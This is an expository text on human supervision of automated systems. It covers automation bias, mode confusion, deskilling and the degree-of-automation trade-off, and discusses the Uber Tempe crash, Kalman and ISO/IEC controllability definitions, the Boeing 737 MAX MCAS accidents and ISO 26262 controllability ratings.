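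Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI advice meant to support a person's reasoning often automates it instead. A doctor who sees the software's diagnosis first may never work through the alternatives. On this view, automation bias and passive monitoring are closely related, because in both the person skips the work needed to understand the case.

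*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All of them had taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received only sound advice. Despite their training, they failed to filter out many of the errors. The trial does not show that they would have done better without a chatbot, because no group worked alone. Errors are probably rarer in practice, which would reduce the total harm but also give doctors less reason to stay suspicious.

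### Losing track of the mode

Mode confusion can affect even an operator who watches closely. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, use the term for any mismatch between the user's mental model of a system and reality. They name three causes, which can compound one another:

- The driver misreads what the system is doing. The car slows on a hill, and the driver thinks that the cruise control has reacted to traffic ahead.
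- The driver has wrong beliefs about what the system can do, for example that emergency braking detects animals when it detects only vehicles.
- The driver knows how the system behaves but misjudges the danger, and looks away from the road although the system cannot handle complicated merges.

The definition is broad enough to include a driver who knows which mode is on but wrongly believes that the brakes will react to a deer. The report also cites an older distinction by Monk between knowing which modes exist and what they do, and knowing which one is active now. The first kind of knowledge is fairly stable, so a questionnaire before the trip can test it. The second can be wrong from one minute to the next, so testers have to check it during the drive. A slow takeover may be a sign that the driver is mistaken about the active mode, but fatigue or inattention can cause the same delay. Van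 der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method captures mode confusion and that testers usually have to combine several.

In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the accident as a possible mode error, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as the crew intended. On this account, the automation worked correctly, but the crew did not know what they had instructed it to do.

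A commentary on aviation, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that cases like this should direct attention to the interface, which must show the automation's state and behaviour whether the automation fails or works as designed. That seems right for the first of the TNO causes. A driver who has never learned what the system cannot detect needs an explanation as well as a clear display.

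### Losing the skill as well

An operator who takes over may handle the situation badly even if she understands it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when. After monitoring for a long time, a formerly skilled operator may also start to overshoot, and she then cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or her own clumsy control is causing the swings. She needs more skill than usual during a takeover, because it normally means that something is already wrong.

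Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on former manual operators whose successors would never acquire the same skills. She also noted that the best systems may require the greatest investment in training, because they need a person least often.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* treats loss of awareness and loss of manual skill as two parts of the same out-of-the-loop problem. They often occur together, but the remedies differ. An operator who has lost awareness needs better information, an earlier warning or more involvement in the task. Even a perfect display will not restore lost skill, which requires practice by hand or in a simulator.

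In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

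The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, so it cannot establish that the software caused it. The patients before and after were different people, and other things at the centres may have changed, such as how many examinations the doctors did each day. Even if the software was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. If so, their detection rate should recover soon after they return to working without it, perhaps even after a reminder, whereas lost skill would recover only with practice. A follow-up that tracked the same doctors week by week after switching the software off could distinguish the two.

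### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

These causes suggest that the more a system does, the better things go in normal operation and the worse they go when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this trade-off to felling trees, where the tallest trees fall hardest. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes over more of a task, or when it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information.

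Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the result rises with every step in automation, −1 if it falls with every step and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

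| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

All four results fit the prediction, but the evidence on failures is fairly thin. Five of the nine experiments found that operators performed worse after a breakdown when they had been using more automation, and the other four found no clear loss. Tau also gives only the direction of an effect, not how much worse the operators did. The awareness result is partly circular, because the researchers counted some errors as signs of lost awareness when an experiment had not tested awareness directly.

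The most striking result came from experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects actions, where the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers therefore recommended that people stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over. This agrees with the experiments on passive monitoring. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1, so the average is weak support on its own.

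Even if the trade-off were firmly established, the right degree of automation would also depend on how often breakdowns occur. As an invented example, suppose that more automation prevents 6 minor losses per 1,000 hours of normal running, but makes each breakdown more harmful by the equivalent of 15 minor losses. The extra automation then reduces total harm only if there are fewer than 0.4 breakdowns per 1,000 hours, or one in 2,500 hours. This calculation treats the harm from each breakdown as fixed. If operators lose attention and skill as breakdowns become rarer, each breakdown will do more harm, and a designer who ignores this will automate too much.

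### The dispute over real control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results would carry over to professional work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they wrote that these doubts came from a series of their own studies. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they then questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions for complex workplaces at all.

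*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a direct test of the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full-scope simulator. A computerised procedure system guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, with a manual condition and three degrees of automation. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close. Crews with more automation coped no worse, and their awareness scores were higher. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the results did not support the model.

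Wickens and colleagues replied that the study tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant broke while the procedure system kept working. More help from a working procedure system could well make a broken valve easier to deal with. The model predicts trouble when the procedure system itself disappears, leaves out a step or gives wrong advice, none of which happened in the study. I think this objection is decisive against reading the study as a refutation of the model, but it doesn't reduce the doubts about the student experiments.

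Their objection to the awareness measure is also persuasive. The operators judged how important various plant parameters were, but a trained operator may know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed at that moment, which is what a SAGAT question would test. In their reply, they also point out that the study had no measure of routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

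Wickens and colleagues give more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning to the crews' own ratings, in which operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. These ratings fit the model, but operators who feel less involved may still cope, perhaps by checking more carefully. The study also had only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition. Comparing two conditions on the same eight crews gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that none exists.

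Both sides could be right about the situations they studied, since automation may help professional crews manage plant faults but leave them vulnerable when the automation itself fails. To test this, researchers would need to return to the full-scope simulator with more crews, measure routine performance, and then make the procedure system go blank in some runs and silently skip a step in others. They would also need to ask the crews about current plant values before the crews noticed the failure.

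If crews with more automation did worse in that test, the trade-off would extend to expert work. If they did not, researchers would need to find out what protects them. It could be teamwork or training, since nuclear operators work in teams and train in simulators, while a student in an experiment usually has only a short practice session. Comparing how students and professionals handle the same failure, and how professionals handle it alone and in crews, would help to separate these explanations. Until then, a designer has some reason to expect the trade-off in a control room but no good estimate of its size.

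### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

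| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives in its lane | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is likely and starts a one-second delay before acting | Still looking down |
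| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken over | Takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second.

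At 44 mph, a car that brakes firmly (7 m/s²) needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. Counting from the first radar detection, the operator therefore had about 4.2 seconds to start braking. She could not have seen everything that the radar detected in the dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had the skill and the means to brake, but when she looked up, she no longer had time to understand the scene.

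The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised her working conditions, finding that Uber had not recognised the risk of complacency or taken adequate measures against it. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. The company prohibited phone use and had cameras that could have revealed it, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

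Those findings make it hard to blame the crash on one person's carelessness. Uber had left a single operator to monitor long stretches of uneventful driving, and the system gave almost no warning even though it had detected the obstacle more than five seconds before the crash. An alert as soon as the system detected an uncertain object ahead might have changed the outcome, but practice in emergency braking would not have.

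## What makes an AI system controllable

The Uber car in Tempe would have slowed down if its operator had braked a few seconds earlier. The car was controllable in the engineers' sense, although nobody controlled it in time. This sense comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with later inputs, determine what it does next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough.

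### Kalman's rank test

The engineer Rudolf Kalman developed the standard test for controllability around 1960. It applies to linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables and the inputs:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of n state variables and u is the list of inputs. The matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, and B describes where the inputs enter. To run the test, an engineer writes B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable if this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its columns are linearly independent.

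The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. The columns of AB are the directions in which the system's own dynamics then carry that push, and multiplying by higher powers of A gives the directions that follow. Powers beyond Aⁿ⁻¹ add no new independent directions. If the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B together do not span all n dimensions of the state, the inputs cannot control some part of it.

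As an invented example, suppose that an upper tank drains into a lower one and that an operator's valve feeds only the lower tank. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which the upper and lower levels differ from normal, and let u be the amount by which the flow through the valve differs from normal:

dx₁/dt = −x₁

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ + u

The rows of A are (−1, 0) and (1, −1), and B is the column (0, 1), so AB = (0, −1). B and AB are multiples of each other, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1, but controllability requires rank 2. The first entry of both columns is zero because the operator's valve cannot affect the upper tank.

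If a plumber moves the valve to the upper tank, B becomes (1, 0) and AB becomes (−1, 1). These columns are independent, so one valve is now enough to control both levels, because water from the upper tank flows into the lower one. The operator can bring the levels to any chosen pair of values but cannot always hold them there, because the lower level stays constant only when the two deviations are equal.

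A variable that nobody can influence can still be safe if it returns to normal by itself. The upper tank in the first version does this, with only about 5% of a disturbance left after three units of time. If a fault made the disturbance grow instead, an operator with a valve only on the lower tank could not stop the upper one from overflowing.

Kalman also defined observability, which is whether someone can work out the full state from the available readings over time. With a gauge on the lower tank, an engineer can infer the upper level from the way the lower one changes. With a gauge only on the upper tank, the engineer can't work out the lower level, because it has no effect on the upper one. A plant with both its valve and its only gauge on the upper tank is therefore controllable but not observable.

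The rank test does not account for the human operator. It shows that some input can move the system to any state in finite time, but that could be a second or a week. A system can pass the test even if its operator knows too little about the state, or decides too slowly, to pick the right input. The test also sets no limit on the size of the inputs. In theory, an operator can move a controllable linear system as fast as she likes with a large enough input, but real valves and arms have limits.

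An engineer also needs to know the matrices A and B. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) cites Kalman's work for the point that control relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. These conditions are realistic for a fuel injector, which engineers can describe fully and then limit by programming. Nobody can write down these matrices for a taxi's driving software together with the street it drives on.

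### The ISO/IEC definition

For AI systems, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a looser definition that needs no equations. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, describes controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. Two conditions are enough to achieve it:

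- The system can represent its states to the controller in such a way that the controller can control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

The first condition resembles observability. The second resembles Kalman's controllability but is much weaker, because it does not require that the controller can bring the system to every state, or even every useful one. A taxi that accepts only the command "stop" arguably meets it, but such a taxi would have been useless to the remote operator in the earlier example, who needed to move hers off the road. Anyone who claims that a system is controllable should therefore also say which states a controller can bring it to.

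The first condition requires the representation to be good enough for the controller to act on, so a display that shows every parameter but confuses the operator would fail. The specification's advice on choosing states is more lenient. It recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough for tests and operations, be reachable through defined operations, and be observable by "qualified stakeholders" through technical means such as logs and debugging tools. A state is observable in this sense even if an engineer only reads about it in a log the next morning, which is too late to help the operator on duty.

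TS 8200 defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, so the controller need not be a person. It treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI's work and one that provides the control. A program that shuts down a trading algorithm after a set loss could be the second. The specification sensibly calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, since a person cannot intervene without it, although having it does not show that anyone will intervene.

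Other standards use the same words differently. According to TS 8200's comparison, ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, lists "user controllability" under usability and emphasises the interface through which a controller acts, whereas TS 8200 focuses more on the functions behind it. A stop button that operators cannot find would mainly be a defect in user controllability, while a clearly marked button that is not connected to anything would be a defect in controllability as TS 8200 uses the term. In the car-safety standard ISO 26262, controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Risk managers use "control" for almost any measure that reduces a risk.

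### Control points and the transfer of control

A controller acts through control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point can be a physical switch, a software function or a subsystem that receives signals. The control points that serve a particular purpose form a "span of control". The span for stopping a remotely supervised taxi might be one button, while steering it around an obstacle might take a dozen commands.

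ISO/IEC describe a transfer of control as a handover of control points from one agent to another. One controller releases them (disengagement of control) and another takes them over (engagement). Engagement can include a confirmation that the new controller has control. Without one, a driver and a car may each assume that the other is steering. The specification also defines an "atomic" operation, which is guaranteed to happen either completely or not at all. An atomic handover could not stop halfway, with the driver in charge of the steering and nobody in charge of the brakes.

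Transferring control to an operator does not ensure that the operator acts in time. In the Tempe crash, the automated system handed over control just before the impact, and the operator braked only afterward. Checking only whether the transfer worked would not have detected this failure.

The specification also covers the resources that a controller spends, such as time, energy and material, and the external effects of control, including side effects. When a remote operator stops a taxi, the passengers are delayed, the cars behind have to brake, and the taxi may block a fire engine. The operator also spends time that another vehicle might need. These drawbacks affect whether people intervene at all. If every stop closes a lane for half an hour, a sensible operator will wait until she is fairly sure a stop is needed, and may then act too late.

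### Safe, unsafe and out of control

A safe state, in TS 8200, is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The possible reasons include a broken communication link, a defect in the system, a lack of resources and a security problem. The driverless taxi shows how the terms apply:

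| What has happened to the taxi | State under the definitions |
|---|---|
| It has stopped on a wide shoulder and the radio link works | Safe, if nothing else is wrong |
| It has stopped behind a blind bend and the link works | Unsafe, but not out of control |
| It has stopped somewhere, and nobody can tell whether there is a bend | Unsafe, because uncertain |
| It has stopped behind the bend and the link is broken | Out of control |

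Safety is different from both stability and correct operation. The taxi behind the bend is stable, since nothing about it changes from one minute to the next, but it is still in danger. The specification lists "safe and unsafe" separately from "operating or failing to operate as specified", so a system can be unsafe while doing exactly what its designers specified.

Whether a system counts as out of control depends partly on which commands count as "feasible". Suppose the operator orders the taxi onto the shoulder, but it cannot get there without the sensor it has lost. The taxi is out of control if the order counts as feasible and merely unsafe if it does not, though the lorry poses the same danger in both cases. A manufacturer could avoid recording out-of-control states by declaring difficult commands infeasible, so an assessor should ask for a list of the commands the system can execute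 in each degraded condition.

The definition also refers only to what the system can do. A car with working brakes and a sleeping driver is not in an out-of-control state under this definition, because it would respond to an instruction if it received one. Most people would call such a car out of control, with some justification.

### Control, oversight and "meaningful human control"

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, two words that laws and guidelines often use interchangeably. They reviewed writing on management and on AI and concluded that control is operational, takes place before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing the damage or giving people incentives to do better. For example, a programmed speed limit and a driver's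 braking are both control, while an inquiry into last month's crashes is oversight.

Oversight and control are not cleanly separated. Manheim and Homewood count testers who attack a system before its release as overseers, although nothing has failed yet. They also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a system in real time and triggers a control when necessary. They argue that any oversight meant to prevent harm must act through a control. They give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector. A manager can describe the inspector as a separate overseer of an automated line or as one part of a larger system that controls its own output. The inspector does the same work in both descriptions, so it is more useful to require the organisation to state which risk the inspector covers, under what conditions the arrangement works and how it can fail.

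Those conditions can change without any change to the machine. In another of their examples, a self-driving car relies on someone in the car who can drive to take over in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. If the owner starts using it to transport children, nobody in the car can take over, even though every control point still works.

"Meaningful human control" is a more demanding idea that became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do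 and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, meaningful control does not require a person at a switch, and having one does not guarantee it. A soldier who fires whenever a screen turns red, with no means of judging why it did, does not make the control meaningful. A well-understood machine with narrow limits might be under meaningful control even when nobody is watching it. The Uber car failed the tracking condition because everyone involved had reason to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but the software made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It is harder to say whether the car met the tracing condition, because the operator could brake but did not know how the software classified objects, and the engineers who did know were not in the car.

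The two conditions help people judge who should answer for a system, and they cover its designers as well as its operator. But they don't provide a test like Kalman's, because people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, for example when a passenger wants to arrive quickly and a pedestrian wants the car to slow down, and there is no agreed way to measure how well a machine tracks either person's reasons. The ISO/IEC conditions are more practical for an operator who has 30 seconds to act, as long as someone also checks the operator.

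### How awareness and control depend on each other

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision: coverage × detection × remediation. To illustrate with invented figures, if reviewers see 90% of a system's decisions, notice 60% of the errors in them and correct 80% of the errors they notice, they correct 43% of all errors. Perfect correction would raise this only to 54%, because reviewers would still miss the other errors. Perfect detection, with correction still at 80%, would raise it to 72%.

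Detection and correction affect each other, although the multiplication treats them as separate quantities. An operator's situation awareness has to include which control points exist, who or what currently holds them, and what downsides using them will have. Even an operator who understands the process perfectly cannot use a switch if she has forgotten that it exists.

Controls also help operators gain situational awareness. People often find out what is wrong by changing something and watching the result, for example by unplugging appliances one at a time to find the faulty one. An operator who can only watch cannot learn this way, which may be one reason why people who only monitor a process understand it less well. Trying a control can be risky, however, so an operator has to understand the system well enough to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

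Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced much the same fault on three flights in 2018 and 2019. The automation was conventional software, not AI, but the flights show how strongly awareness and control affect each other.

### What pilots could do about MCAS

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or trim it, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the control column. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and these tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, according to the NTSB's September 2019 safety recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing therefore added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which trimmed the nose down when a single sensor reported too steep an angle, even if that reading was false.

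Pilots had two ways to counter MCAS. They could use switches on the control wheel to trim the nose up electrically, which stopped or reversed MCAS. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Or they could use two cutout switches on the central console to disconnect the trim motor from MCAS. This also disconnected their own electric trim, so they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. In ISO/IEC terms, the cutout switches were a control point with a considerable cost of control.

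Pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first accident. Pilots did have a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", a stabiliser that keeps moving without a command, and it included using the cutout switches. Boeing relied on pilots to recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser.

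### Three flights with a false sensor reading

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air flight 043 took off from Denpasar for Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and kept shaking for about 96 minutes until landing. He compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. When the nose kept dropping, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. After three automatic trim movements, the captain decided he had a runaway stabiliser and moved the trim switches to cutout. He later switched the trim motor back on, but the nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off again. The crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta.

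This crew regained control without knowing the cause. In his report to the airline, the captain suspected that a different trim function was running in the wrong direction because of a difference in speed readings. He understood enough to pick the right switch, and he confirmed the choice by switching the motor back on. He did not record in the maintenance log that the column had shaken or that he had used the cutout switches. Somebody set the switches back to normal after landing, so the next crew did not learn what he had discovered.

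That crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, as Lion Air flight 610, and saw the same indications. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain countered each time with electric trim. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and began to read it. One step is to compare the speed indicators once the aircraft is in trim and stable. MCAS kept the aircraft out of that state, so the crew could not finish the checklist that was meant to identify the problem.

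The captain then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much he had been trimming. The first officer's trim inputs were too small. KNKT found that the force on the control column rose to 103 pounds (about 46 kg) while the aircraft continued to descend. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The transfer of control met the ISO/IEC definition because the first officer received every control point he needed, even though he did not know how much trim had kept the aircraft in the air.

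Nine days after the crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a false angle reading and an instruction to move the switches to cutout and leave them there. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced an angle reading that was 59 degrees too high. They discussed the cutout switches and moved them. By then MCAS had trimmed the nose well down, and the captain had only partly corrected this. The crew understood both the fault and its remedy, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had just disconnected the motor that could have restored it.

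According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the crew confirmed that manual trim "was not working". The trim wheel was not necessarily broken, because air pressure on the tail can make it very hard or impossible to turn by hand when an aircraft flies fast and its pilots pull hard on the column. The engines of flight 302 stayed at take-off thrust, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, and the resulting speed would have made the wheel harder to turn. (The 103 pounds on the Lion Air flight were a force on the column, not on the wheel.) Kalman's test would count the wheel as an input however much force it required.

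About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

If the crew had used electric trim to rebalance the aircraft before they moved the switches, they would have had little left to correct by hand. Lower thrust would probably have helped too. The control might therefore have been effective even on this flight, which looks like a plain failure of control, if the crew had known more about its limits. That does not make the pilots the main cause, because they had only a few minutes to discover these limits while the captain's control column was shaking.

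Investigators still disagree about how much human performance contributed to the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian final report of December 2022, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, caused by the false reading. NTSB (2023) disputed several findings and objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. Both positions are compatible with the recorded events, since MCAS created the danger and the crew's actions affected whether they could escape it. A designer who considered only one of these factors would miss part of what needs fixing.

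### The pilots whom Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB, Boeing's safety assessment assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise such an input, counter it with normal control movements and without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow memorised procedures. On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing wrongly assumed crews could deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds. It adds that a higher class would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed the design problems.

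Pilots on the recorded flights reacted much more slowly. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic trim movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, or some 12 seconds after it began. He may have pulled on the column sooner, so this is not a strict test of the three-second figure. On Lion Air flight 043, whose crew survived, the captain had already declared an urgent problem to air traffic control when he noticed the trim moving by itself, and he stopped it more than two minutes after that call. He had help from a third pilot and knew that engineers had just replaced the left angle sensor.

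Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but its engineers produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose dropping. They did not experience the false sensor reading that set off MCAS in the accidents, or its other effects. On the accident flights, the column shook and the crews saw messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew also had to respond to eight heading instructions from air traffic control. Each alert suggested a different checklist, and none of them named MCAS.

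An "AOA DISAGREE" message might have pointed to the cause. Boeing had designed the 737 MAX to display it when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the software did so only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which Lion Air had not bought, so its pilots were not shown that the sensors disagreed. KNKT believes that the crew of flight 043 would most likely have reported the message if they had seen it, and that this would have led the engineers to the faulty sensor.

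Boeing therefore classified the hazard on the assumption that pilots would recognise the fault at once, which it had tested only under favourable conditions. This assumption made the control look adequate, so Boeing had less reason to make the fault rarer or easier to recognise. When the NTSB issued its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

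The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. For MCAS, a fair simulator test would have given ordinary airline crews a false sensor reading without warning and timed how long they took to reach the cutout switches. The test would have had to continue until the crews had trimmed the aircraft by hand at the speed it had reached by then.

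## Measuring how many people can control a failure

Boeing put an MCAS fault in a milder hazard class because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Car manufacturers make the same kind of assumption about drivers for every dangerous fault they analyse under the car-safety standard ISO 26262. In this standard, unlike in TS 8200, "controllability" depends on how people react.

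The first edition of ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside support. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) quotes this definition in its comparison of six safety standards for NHTSA. Besides the driver, the persons involved can include passengers and people near the car, such as a cyclist who swerves out of the way. Engineers have to estimate how likely these people are to gain enough control to avoid the harm.

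### How the rating affects the engineering

Engineers make this estimate during the hazard analysis, early in a car's design. They combine a malfunction, such as a loss of power steering, with a driving situation, such as a motorway bend, and rate the resulting hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood of the driving situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. Together the ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system.

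*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for the standard's lookup table. Engineers can add the three ratings if none of them is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. With a lower sum, or a zero in any rating, the event needs only ordinary quality management.

The table applies this rule to a potentially fatal event in a common driving situation (S3 and E4). Engineers customarily attach these percentages to the classes as guidance.

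| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can avoid the harm | Level required at S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | No ASIL |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

Overestimating how many drivers can control a failure therefore lowers the engineering requirements. If a manufacturer rates an event C1 when C3 would be correct, the requirement drops from ASIL D to ASIL B, although the fault and its possible consequences are the same. Of the 36 combinations of ratings without a zero, only one leads to ASIL D, and half lead to no ASIL at all. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that deploys by mistake under ASIL D, a failure of the brake lights under ASIL B and a failure of both rear lights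 under ASIL A.

Van Eikema Hommes illustrates the effect with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. A driver leaves the motorway on a tight exit ramp with the system switched on. Because its radar is limited, the system may not slow the car enough to avoid hitting the one in front. The severity is S3 and the exposure E2. The standard's examples rate an unavailable driver-assistance system as C0 or C1, so this event needs no ASIL. At C3 the sum would be 8, and the event would need ASIL B. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the C0 or C1 rating, especially since pilots have often had trouble sharing control with automation.

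In this example, a different driving situation could still raise the hazard's level, because the level comes from the worst situation. Also, a radar that cannot detect objects around a bend has not malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of the second edition on hazard analysis, covers malfunctions but not nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough.

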